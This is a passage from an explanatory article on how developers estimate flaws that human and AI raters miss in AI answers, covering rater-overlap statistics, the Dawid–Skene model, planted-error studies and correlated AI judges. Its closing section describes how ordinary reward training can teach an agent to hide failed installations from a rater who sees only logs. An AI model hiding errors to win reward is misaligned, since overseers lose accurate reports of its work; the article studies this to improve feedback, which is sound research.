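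Ecologists get a similar overlap by visiting each site several times. If observers notice a species only half the time when it is present, a second visit will find it again at about half the sites where they first saw it. *Modeling complex species-environment relationships through spatially-varying coefficient occupancy models* (Doser, Finley and colleagues, 2023) states the usual conditions: the species doesn't come or go between visits, there are no false sightings, and the visits are independent given whether the species is present. The paper adds that several observers can take the place of several visits. For AI answers, using different people is safer, because one person may miss the same flaw on every reading.

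### Allowing false alarms

Real raters also flag answers that have nothing wrong with them. Each answer can get a flag from both Ann and Ben, only Ann, only Ben, or neither. The shares of these four patterns add up to 100%, so the developer observes three independent quantities. But there are five unknowns: the flaw rate, two noticing rates and two false alarm rates.

A third rater, Cleo, raises the number of patterns to eight and the number of observable quantities to seven. She adds only two unknowns, so there are now seven unknowns too. The table shows what her flags contribute by comparing two explanations that fit everything Ann and Ben did.

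| | 300 flawed answers, no false alarms | 120 flawed answers, some false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's noticing and false alarm rates | 60% and 0% | 92.5% and 7.8% |
| Ben's noticing and false alarm rates | 50% and 0% | 77.0% and 6.5% |
| Cleo's noticing and false alarm rates | 40% and 0% | 61.6% and 5.2% |
| Answers flagged by Ann, by Ben, by Cleo | 180, 150, 120 | 180, 150, 120 |
| Flagged by Ann and Ben, Ann and Cleo, Ben and Cleo | 90, 72, 60 | 90, 72, 60 |
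| Flagged by all three | 36 | 53 |

Even the totals for each pair of raters are the same. Only the number of answers that all three flag separates the explanations.

The flaw rate f can be worked out directly. For each pair of raters, take the share of answers that both flag and subtract the product of their separate flag rates. For Ann and Ben this covariance c is 0.09 − 0.18 × 0.15 = 0.063. Then let T be the corresponding quantity for all three, the average product of their deviations from their own flag rates. If the raters' mistakes are independent,

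T² / (c_AB × c_AC × c_BC) = (1 − 2f)² / (f(1 − f))

The individual raters' rates have cancelled out. In the example, the left side is 0.76, which gives f = 0.3 but also f = 0.7. If f is 0.7, 700 answers are flawed and nobody ever flags them, while Ann, Ben and Cleo wrongly flag 60%, 50% and 40% of the 300 sound ones. This ambiguity resembles the reversed split that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and no amount of data removes it.

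*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) rules out swapped labels with an extra assumption, for instance that one chosen rater flags flawed answers more often than sound ones. This assumption is usually mild, but it could fail on questions where the chosen rater shares a popular misconception. The method would then swap the labels "flawed" and "sound" throughout.

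### The Dawid–Skene model

The general version of this approach comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their model assumes that each rater has their own error rates, which are the same for all items with the same true state. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once you know an item's true state, knowing one rater's mistakes doesn't help you predict another's.

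The EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", fits the model by alternating between two calculations. It might begin by treating the majority verdicts as true and calculating each rater's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each answer is flawed, recalculates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

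In the example without false alarms, a majority vote flags only 150 of the 300 flawed answers. The Dawid–Skene model recovers the total of 300 but can't identify exactly which ones. Of the 736 answers that Ann, Ben and Cleo all pass, 36 are flawed, so each of the 736 has about a 5% chance of a flaw.

The theorem behind this is due to the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, show how widely it applies. Write each rater's habits as a table with a row for each true state and a column for each verdict. Ann's rows are (60%, 40%) for flawed answers and (0%, 100%) for sound ones. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number k such that any k of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With r true states and three conditionally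 independent raters of ranks I₁, I₂ and I₃, the data determine all the rates, up to swapped labels, if

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

With two kinds of answer, flawed and sound, r is 2 and the right side is 6. A rater who flags the two at different rates has rank 2, so the ranks of three such raters add up to exactly 6, which is just enough. A rater who flags both equally often has rank 1 and contributes nothing. Two raters never give a unique answer without further assumptions.

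Hanada and Futami show that two raters are enough if the developer can divide the answers into two groups with different flaw rates. Each group gives three observable quantities, so the two groups together give six, which matches the number of unknowns: a flaw rate for each group, and a noticing rate and a false alarm rate for each rater. The statisticians Hui and Walter introduced this design in 1980 for imperfect medical tests. Its weak point is the assumption that each rater has the same error rates in both groups. If the groups are answers to easy and hard questions, the flaw rates will probably differ, but so will the noticing rates.

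### More than two kinds of answer

If the developer wants to distinguish several grades of quality, counting unknowns no longer reliably shows how many raters are enough. Allman and colleagues describe a case, due to the statistician Leo Goodman, with four raters who each say yes or no and three true classes. There are 15 observable quantities and only 14 unknowns, yet the data don't determine the unknowns, because some of them can change together without changing any observable quantity.

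Allman and colleagues prove that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 raters giving yes-or-no verdicts are enough for r classes, except when the rates coincide in certain exact ways. The brackets mean rounding up, so two classes need three raters, three or four classes need five, and five to eight classes need seven under this formula. The proof divides the raters into three blocks and treats each block as one rater with more possible verdicts. For example, two yes-or-no raters become a single rater with four possible verdicts.

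Raters who can name any of the classes provide more information. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) prove in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* that three labels with the same error rates are then necessary and sufficient for any number of classes, as long as the labels are informative. Labels are informative if the error table has full rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others.

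Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, arrive at 2C − 1 labels for C classes. That is also three for two classes, but nine for five. They argue that full rank is hard to ensure with many classes and to translate into a property of real annotators, so they don't assume it. If raters always recognized bad and good answers but called a mediocre one bad half the time and good the other half, their row for mediocre answers would be the average of the other two, and three labels wouldn't be enough, but five would. If they treated mediocre and good answers exactly alike, no number of labels would separate the two grades.

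These numbers are labels per answer, and the developer still needs many answers to measure the overlaps. Many preference datasets have too few labels per answer. The LMArena release, for example, has one vote per conversation.

Both papers discuss borrowing the missing labels from similar items. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which over 99% of items had the same true label as their two nearest neighbours when the similarity measure was learned from clean labels. The figure was mostly around 80% when the measure was learned from noisy labels. Borrowing also relies again on the smoothness assumption, which doesn't help with flaws that raters always miss.

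### A flaw that everyone misses

Now change one thing about the 300 flaws. Ann and Ben can see 200 of them, but the other 100 are invented citations that neither would ever question. Ann still flags 180 answers and Ben still flags 150. All of these flags now fall among the 200 visible flaws, so the overlap is larger, at 135 instead of 90. The estimate becomes

180 × 150 / 135 = 200

The formula estimates Ann's noticing rate at 90% and Ben's at 75%, when the true rates are still 60% and 50%. It also estimates that there are five flawed answers that both raters missed, when there are actually 105.

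More raters with the same blind spot don't help. With four raters, the Dawid–Skene model has nine unknowns and 15 observable quantities, so the data could contradict it in six ways, but they don't. Because nobody notices anything wrong with the 100 answers, raters flag them exactly as often as sound ones, and the model fits perfectly with a flaw rate of 20%.

So a good fit is not evidence that the raters found everything. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, treat this as a missing-data problem. Every estimate of the total depends on an assumption about how the individuals on the lists relate to those on none of them, and the lists provide no way to test it. Models that fit the lists equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. They apply this to civilian deaths in the Kosovo war, where a wrong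 assumption would also be hard to notice. They advise publishing no estimate if nobody can justify an assumption for the data in question.

Flaws that raters sometimes notice can still make the estimate too low. Suppose Ann and Ben each notice 90% of 150 easy flaws and 10% of 150 hard ones. Each finds 150 flaws and they have 123 in common, so the estimated total is 183 instead of 300. Their mistakes are dependent even though they never talked to each other, because both tend to miss the hard flaws. Preference comparisons probably have the same problem, since a difference that takes a lot of work to check lowers β for most raters at once.

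Ecologists face this problem when they estimate population size from capture records. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that when some animals are easier to detect than others, reasonable models can predict practically the same records from populations of very different sizes, even with very large samples. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) added that the problem persists even if every animal's chance of detection is above some fixed minimum.

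*On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) shows that data of this kind still support lower bounds on the total. The estimate is too low in both examples above, so a developer could treat it as a minimum. That wouldn't be safe if the raters had different specialities. If Ann notices 80% of 150 factual errors and 20% of 150 arithmetic errors, and Ben does the reverse, each flags 150 answers but they have only 48 in common. The estimate is then 469, well above the true total of 300.

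### Which dependence can a model allow for?

Whether the data can reveal dependence between raters is partly a matter of counting.

| Raters | Observable quantities | Unknowns without false alarms | Unknowns with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 6 | 11 |

With two raters, the estimate uses every observable quantity, leaving none to test whether the raters are independent. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes the independence of two lists as untestable. The developer can only make independence more plausible, by comparing answers that are alike in length, topic and anything else that affects how easily raters notice a flaw. With three raters and no false alarms, three observable quantities are left over, which the developer can use to test for dependence between pairs of raters or to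 include that dependence in the estimate. If raters also raise false alarms, testing requires a fourth rater.

The usual tool is a log-linear model, which has a separate term for the dependence within each pair of raters, each trio and so on. To get an estimate, the analyst assumes that the term involving all the raters is zero. With three raters, this means that the link between Ann's and Ben's flags is equally strong among the flaws Cleo found and among those she missed.

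Return to the case with 200 visible and 100 invisible flaws, and let Cleo notice 60% of the visible ones.

| | Ann and Ben | Ann only | Ben only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws Cleo found | 81 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| Flaws Cleo missed | 54 | 18 | 6 | ? |

In the top row, the odds that Ben found a flaw are three to one whether Ann found it (81 to 27) or not (9 to 3), so their flags are unrelated. For the same to hold in the bottom row, the missing number must be 2, but it is actually 102. The model allows for dependence within every pair of raters, but it assumes away the three-way dependence that a shared blind spot creates. With a fourth rater, the analyst could include dependence within trios and assume away only the term for all four, but a flaw that all four miss would still go uncounted.

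Raters don't all have to be independent of one another. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) assumes only that one known pair of lists is independent among otherwise similar individuals. The remaining lists can depend on that pair in any way. This suggests choosing two raters who work very differently, such as one who reads for sense and one who looks up every reference. But the developer has to know in advance which pair is independent.

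*Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) allows for false alarms and lets labels within a group depend on one another, as long as the groups can be pooled into three blocks that are independent given the true state. Nine raters from three agencies could meet this condition if raters within an agency share habits and the agencies have nothing in common. Nine copies of one AI judge would not meet it, because they would form a single block.

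In *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) study images with several tags, where a noisy tag for "water" also carries information about whether "fish" is correct. They prove that three noisy tags determine the error rates of one of them if the other two are independent given its true value, but not if they are dependent. Two tags are enough if the developer already knows how one of them relates to that true value, which requires information from outside the noisy tags.

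### What disagreement reveals

When raters disagree about two answers, they may have different values, or they may be guessing. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, examine whether a developer can tell these apart. In their model, a person shown two answers may prefer either one or have no preference. A forced choice hides the lack of preference, and the model assumes that people with no preference pick each answer with equal probability.

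Three quantities describe the responses to a pair of answers. The average preference μ runs from −1, if everyone prefers the second answer, to 1, if everyone prefers the first. Lasting disagreement τ is the variance across people of each person's average response. The share of non-answers is α.

With anonymous forced choices, the chance of choosing the first answer is (1 + μ)/2, so the votes determine only μ. An even split fits three very different situations.

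| Behind a 50–50 vote | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with an earlier vote | Share who would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people again separates firm preferences from the rest. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which different people disagree, minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves, equals τ/2. An option to abstain reveals α directly. To learn all three quantities, the developer needs both repeat votes and abstentions. The researchers tested this only on simulated data. The method also requires repeat votes to be independent given the person's lasting views. Someone who remembers their first vote and sticks to it will seem to have a firmer preference than they do.

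In the earlier example of two answers about the dose of a medicine, the correct one got 52 votes out of 100. Perhaps four raters know the usual dose and always choose correctly, while the other 96 guess at random. Two different raters would then disagree 49.9% of the time, and a rater who voted twice would change their answer 48% of the time on average. Measuring such a small gap reliably would take thousands of repeat votes. Letting raters abstain works much better here, because if the 96 admit that they can't tell, the four remaining votes all go to the correct answer. The developer still has to find out why those four are so consistent, since a firm preference can come from knowledge or from taste.

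All of this depends on at least some raters noticing the error or sensing that they might be missing something. A flaw that everyone misses causes neither disagreement nor abstention. If the answer with the misplaced decimal point is also better written, every rater may choose it both times they are asked. A unanimous vote rules out lasting disagreement and hidden non-answers, so μ, τ and α are all known exactly, but the reward model still learns to score the answer with the tenfold overdose higher.

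## Do raters of AI answers miss the same flaws?

Estimating missed flaws from the overlap between raters' flags works only if some raters notice what others overlook, and we can't tell from the flags alone whether they do. To find out, some researchers compare groups of raters with different backgrounds, and others plant errors in a text so that they know in advance what there is to find.

### Experts and crowd workers

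MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 9.2% of these, the crowd workers and the experts chose opposite answers. On another 14.4%, one group chose a winner and the other called it a tie.

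Jha found that two groups of raters picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, an older set of human votes. The groups were the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts, so both had some claim to expertise.

When two unanimous groups choose opposite answers, at least one group has chosen the worse answer, unless they are applying different standards. Averaged over the two groups, unanimous verdicts in this part of MultiPref must therefore be wrong at least 4.6% of the time. The experts' labels can't serve as the truth either, because the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of all MultiPref comparisons, including cases where one chose a winner and the other a tie.

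But the 9.2% doesn't show that members of a group share blind spots, because agreement between two people is weak evidence that they are right even when their mistakes are independent. If each of the four raters independently chose the worse answer 18% of the time and never called a tie, unanimous pairs would contradict each other about 9% of the time.

Comparisons where the four raters split two against two would allow a sharper test. Four people can form two pairs in three ways, so if the raters are independent and equally accurate, the two crowd workers should oppose the two experts in a third of these splits. A higher share would mean that raters in the same group share mistakes or values, or that one group is more accurate.

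When Jha used the labels to rank the six models, the disagreements cancelled out and both groups produced the same ranking. This was partly luck, since Jha estimates that with ten models, switching groups would change the ranking 86% of the time. Moreover, a reward model learns from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking of models is weak evidence that the reward model learns from the right labels.

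### Looking for planted errors

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) tested 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, software engineering, product management and design. Each edited a plan for analysing how employees use Copilot, an AI assistant, and then wrote a critique of a notebook containing the analysis. They had 30 minutes for both tasks and no help from AI. The researchers had planted eight defects, five in both documents and three only in the notebook.

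| Planted defect | People who caught it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| The analysis drops employees who never use the assistant | 14 |
| It measures adoption with a single number | 12 |
| It compares departments but not levels of seniority | 12 |
| The main chart for decision-makers is a bar chart of correlations | 8 |
| It treats any correlation above 0.3 as conclusive | 5 |
| A chart's axis makes near-zero correlations look large | 3 |
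| The code doesn't do what the text claims | 0 |
| The text never mentions that the analysis found no relationship | 0 |

People could spot the first five by reading the text. To find the last three, they had to check a chart or a claim against the numbers or the code, and almost nobody did.

Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern. All 20 participants missed the same two of the notebook's eight defects. Overall, they made 31 of 160 possible catches, or 19%. If all eight defects had been equally easy to notice and people had noticed them independently, the chance of all 20 missing a particular one would have been about 1.3%.

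The group was fairly diverse. Designers tended to question the purpose and visuals, product managers asked about the audience, and data scientists and engineers focused on the method. None of these habits led anyone to compare the written interpretation with the results. However, the sample is small, one researcher graded the critiques, and some participants may have noticed a defect without thinking it worth mentioning.

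Participants also missed an error that nobody had planted. In an earlier task, the same people used an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, so the label had to be constructed. In 11 of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, the label came from the same columns that the model then used to predict it, which made the model's high accuracy meaningless. None of the 11 people responsible noticed, including four whom the study classed as experts.

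AI reviewers also miss some of the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. Some errors were false statements, and others were deletions of something a reader would need. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. For example, no system flagged that one paper was missing its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

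GPT-5.5 missed 29 errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 40, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 58, and the two commercial tools missed 43 and 70. If their misses had been independent, these five alone would have left only about two errors uncaught, fewer than the seven that remained.

Litvak used a language model to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand. A few of the planted errors may not be real errors, and nobody knows whether mistakes in ordinary papers resemble the planted ones.

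People have trouble with omissions too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one AI-written explanation of why the behaviour in a picture and a short text was or wasn't morally acceptable. The researchers had left some explanations free of errors and edited others to contain one kind of error. They asked each worker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

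| Planted error | People who reported an error | Implied noticing rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 28% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 60% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 63% |

The last column corrects for false alarms by assuming that people who don't notice the error still report one 15.5% of the time. On that assumption, people noticed fewer than three in ten missing steps. AI models given the same task also did much worse on omissions than on the other errors. This matters because omissions were the most common error Park and colleagues found in unedited AI explanations. Each person saw only one explanation, so the study shows which kinds of error are hard to notice, but not whether the same people tend to miss them.

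### Confident wording and other shared cues

Raters can also make the same mistake because they react to the same feature of an answer. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either assertively or hesitantly, and had crowd workers mark the errors in the answers. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the examples themselves for each type of error. The crowd workers reported too few factual errors overall, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

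That experiment used models that are now long out of date, and it treated the researchers' own labels as the truth. In a newer study, Park and colleagues avoided the second problem by planting the errors themselves. They also varied the tone, with phrases such as "without doubt" in some explanations and "likely" or "perhaps" in others. The odds that a person would report an error were about 0.6 times as high with a confident tone as with a neutral one. If half of the readers would report an error in a neutral explanation, about 38% would report it in a confident one. The tone had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the AI's verdict or said they trusted it.

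The estimate pools explanations with and without planted errors, so it doesn't show how tone affects raters. Confident wording may stop people from noticing errors, which the comparison model would represent as lower attention (β). Or it may make them less willing to report anything, which the model would represent as a default (η) in favour of confident answers. In either case, adding more raters wouldn't cancel the effect.

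Raters may also share an incentive to report fewer flaws. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people correcting labels suggested by an AI system showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

### AI judges as extra raters

AI judges are a cheap way to add raters, so it matters whether they make the same mistakes as one another. Researchers measure this with the correlation ρ between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges always fail on the same items. If the average correlation among n judges is ρ, their average verdict is about as reliable as that of

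n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

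The Dawid–Skene model lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%, from 72.0% with a simple majority vote, which makes sense because the model treats agreement as a sign of reliability.

Kohli estimates that ten people doing the same tasks would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, which seems to favour people over AI judges. But the comparison can't detect a blind spot that most people share, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority verdict of 100 people. If most people overlook something, their verdict counts as correct and an AI judge that notices it counts as wrong.

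Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated AI judges' errors are when they make preference judgments. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each about 92% accurate on 400 comparisons from RewardBench, a benchmark with reference answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models made little difference, since the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

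Mistakes in the reference answers could explain much of this. Suppose that 5% of them are wrong and that three judges independently misjudge 3.3% of comparisons. Each judge would appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.56, because all three would usually be marked wrong on the same faulty items. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by randomly flipping up to 10% of the reference answers, and the correlation barely changed. But they used ten much weaker judges, whose own errors far outnumbered the flipped answers.

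AI judges also seem to agree more with crowd workers than with experts. Jha had three openly available models, two from Qwen and one from Google, judge a sample of MultiPref comparisons. Each agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Where the two majorities differed, one of the Qwen models agreed with the crowd 46% of the time, with the experts 34% of the time, and with neither in the remaining cases. Because the comparisons have no known right answer, these figures show how often verdicts matched, not whether the judges and raters made the same errors. The judges also reversed between 24% and 45% of their verdicts when Jha swapped the order of the answers.

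### Which kinds of diversity help?

Litvak's result is the strongest evidence that a varied group catches more errors, since pooling raised the number caught from 71 to 93. The gain came from combining different models, with a small contribution from the commercial tools. Running the same model three times found nothing new. This doesn't contradict the correlations that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found, because judges can make many of the same mistakes and still catch some flaws that others miss.

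However, Litvak counted an error as caught if any system reported it. Preference training works more like a vote, so if one rater in ten notices a flaw, the other nine can outvote that person. Accepting every report would avoid this but would also accept every false alarm, and Litvak didn't measure false alarms. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 planted errors. Some of the other comments were probably right, since the papers had flaws besides the planted ones, but somebody would have to check them.

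Mixing strong and weak judges produced more independence than mixing judges from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. When a frontier judge was wrong, a small one was wrong about 43% of the time, compared with 34% overall. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok did better on that dataset, with 93.3%, but the mixed panel did better on a second dataset, about safety, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

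A rater with different knowledge can also catch flaws that others miss. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos. One video wrongly placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, when cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they didn't know enough biology to judge it. An AI judge caught the mistake. Dong and colleagues found at most 16 cases in which the AI may have noticed something the human raters missed, but the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments first.

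The experts could also catch some of the AI's mistakes. When Dong and colleagues replaced some of the AI's scores with misleading ones, the experts rejected 44% of the misleading scores and 10% of the accurate ones. Even then they rarely changed their own ratings, so a developer who collected only the final scores would miss most of what they had noticed.

Adding a rater seems to help when that rater knows or checks something the others don't. A different employer, job title or model provider doesn't guarantee this. To catch the flaws that raters missed most often, a developer could ask one rater to compare every claim with its evidence and give another a list of what a complete answer must contain. None of these studies tested dividing the work this way.

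### What public datasets record

Few public preference datasets can be used to check whether raters make the same mistakes, because doing so requires several ratings of the same item and a way to track each rater, or at least each group, across items.

| Dataset | Ratings of the same item | Who gave them | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Four | 227 identified people, crowd workers and experts | Dependence within and between groups |
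| MT-Bench | Several on some items | Labelled as authors or experts | Differences between the two groups, on 292 items |
| PRISM | One | One participant per conversation | Nothing about shared mistakes |
| HelpSteer2, main release | Only combined scores | Not recorded | Nothing about shared mistakes |
| HelpSteer2, disagreement set | Several | Only each rating's position in the list | Disagreement on an item, but not a person's habits |

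Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, treated each rating position in HelpSteer2's disagreement set (first rating, second rating and so on) as if it were one person. They found differences between the positions, but the first ratings of two items may come from different people. Their method estimates each rater's reliability with a version of the Dawid–Skene model, which will tend to give a lower estimate to a rater who notices a flaw that the others usually miss.

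Even MultiPref doesn't record which answer was really better, so it can show that raters' verdicts are correlated, but not whether the correlation comes from shared mistakes or shared values.

A small set of carefully checked answers would help show whether raters miss the same flaws. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, corrects for annotators' mistakes by assuming that they don't depend on the true label or on the content of the text. The planted-error studies suggest that this is false for AI answers, since people missed some kinds of flaw far more often than others. Nakamura also provides a way to test the assumption with only a few labels made by the researcher. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a similar test for whether several imperfect raters make independent mistakes.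 It also recommends using both people and AI models as raters, because their errors may differ, and hiding the other labels from the people. Both tests work only if whoever checks the answers notices what the raters missed. Planting errors avoids that problem, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

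## What if we know how raters see and judge?

A developer can plant errors in some answers to measure how often a rater notices flaws and how often they raise false alarms. Those two rates make up a simple rater model, an explicit account of how a rater turns what they see and believe into a judgment. If the model is right, the developer can infer an answer's quality from raters' judgments, sometimes even when all raters share a blind spot.

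### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a developer slips 200 flawed and 200 sound answers into a rater's work. The rater flags 120 of the flawed ones and 8 of the sound ones, so the noticing rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 4%. In the rater's ordinary work, flags come from both sources:

flag rate = flaw rate × noticing rate + (1 − flaw rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the flaw rate gives the correction formula:

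flaw rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (noticing rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose we know that a rater flags 60% of flawed answers and 4% of sound ones. If the rater flags 180 of 1,000 ordinary answers, the flaw rate is (0.18 − 0.04) / (0.60 − 0.04), or 25%. The rater flagged 150 of the 250 flawed answers, and the other 30 flags were false alarms.

Hanada and Futami apply this correction to individual labels. In the example, each flag would count as 1.71 flaws and each pass as −0.07. Neither value makes sense for a single answer, but over the 1,000 answers they add up to 250 flaws. In partly simulated tests, adjusting a model's predicted probabilities to fit the corrected labels brought them much closer to the true frequencies, while adjusting them to fit the raw labels could make them worse.

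The formula uses only one rater's rates, so it works even if raters' mistakes aren't independent. A developer with several raters can correct each one's judgments separately and average the results. Hanada and Futami prove that any fixed weighted average is still right in expectation, however strongly the raters' mistakes depend on one another. Averaging does remove less of the noise when the mistakes are dependent.

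In the earlier example of Ann and Ben, 100 of the 300 flawed answers contain invented citations that neither rater would ever question. Ann flagged 180 answers and Ben 150, and the overlap between their flags gave an estimate of 200 flawed answers. If the developer knows that Ann notices 60% of all flaws and Ben 50%, dividing each rater's count by that rate gives the correct total, since 180 / 0.6 = 300 and 150 / 0.5 = 300.

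But the developer learns those rates only if a third of the flawed test answers also contain invented citations. If the test includes only flaws that Ann and Ben can see, Ann will notice 90% of them and Ben 75%. Both corrections then give a total of 200, which is wrong, and their agreement makes it look more trustworthy.

Hanada and Futami assume that a rater has one error rate for all flawed answers and another for all sound ones, whatever score the model gave them. Easy test items could break this assumption. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people noticed about 63% of contradictions but only 28% of missing steps. If a developer planted contradictions but the real flaws were mostly missing steps, the estimated flaw rate would be less than half the true rate. Raters may also take more care when they recognize a test item, or become more alert after finding several errors in a row.

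Small mistakes in the measured rates matter most for raters who can barely tell flawed answers from sound ones, because the formula divides by the gap between the two rates. Suppose a rater notices 10% of flaws, has a false alarm rate of 4%, and flags 5.5% of answers. The true flaw rate is 25%, but if the developer measured the false alarm rate as 5%, the formula would give 10%. For the rater who notices 60%, the same mistake would lower the estimate only from 25% to 23.6%.

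We can correct comparisons in a similar way. If we learn β and η from test pairs, the real difference is Δ = (log odds − η) / β. In the medicine example, where the log odds were 0.08, a β of 0.04 and no default (η = 0) imply a difference of 2. If the errors in the test pairs were easier to spot and gave a β of 0.4, the estimate would be only 0.2.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also misjudge an answer because they never see the relevant part. An AI agent that installs software may run dozens of commands, while the rater sees only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Leon Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such a rater. The rater forms a belief about what happened, works out the average value under that belief, and compares two logs by these averages, following the Bradley–Terry rule.

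In this small example, an installation can succeed, fail with an error message, or fail while the agent hides the error. Both a successful installation and a hidden error can leave the log empty. The percentages show what the rater believes after seeing each log.

| Log | Success | Hidden error | Visible error | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success message | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Empty | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.5 |
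| Error message | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1 |

These percentages form the belief matrix, B. The first row establishes that success is worth 1, assuming it is worth the same with or without a message. The second row then gives the value of a hidden error:

0.5 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (value of a hidden error)

So a hidden error is worth −4. The result depends heavily on the rater's belief, even though an empty log scores 0.5 in every case.

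| Rater's belief that an empty log means success | Value of a hidden error |
|---|---|
| 90% | −4 |
| 80% | −1.5 |
| 50% | 0 |

For the same deduction, a rater who is more confident of success must dislike hidden errors more. Someone who is 90% sure of success and still takes off half a point must think the remaining 10% is very bad. A hidden error counts as worse than a visible one if the rater is more than 75% sure of success, and as better if the rater is less sure than that. A developer who misjudges how sure the rater is could therefore teach the agent to hide errors.

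Ordinary training makes that mistake without modeling beliefs. It scores every empty log 0.5, including those with a hidden error, and every visible error −1. An agent whose installation has failed therefore gains 1.5 points by hiding the error.

### What the belief matrix can't recover

Knowing the belief matrix perfectly may not be enough to determine the values. Suppose the rater never sees a success message, so the first row is missing. Then no comparison could reveal a change that raises the value of success by 1 and lowers the value of a hidden error by 9, because the score of an empty log would stay the same (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0).

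Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the values, up to a harmless constant, exactly when ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}. Here ker B is the set of changes in value that leave every score the same, and im Γ is the set of changes that are possible if the value of a whole task is the sum of rewards for the situations the agent passes through. The changes that belong to both sets are the remaining ambiguity.

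The second set can help a lot. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may install NumPy, a software package. A successful installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had skipped it. The rater's scores still determine all the values, because changing the value of skipping would also change the value of other sequences that the rater sees clearly.

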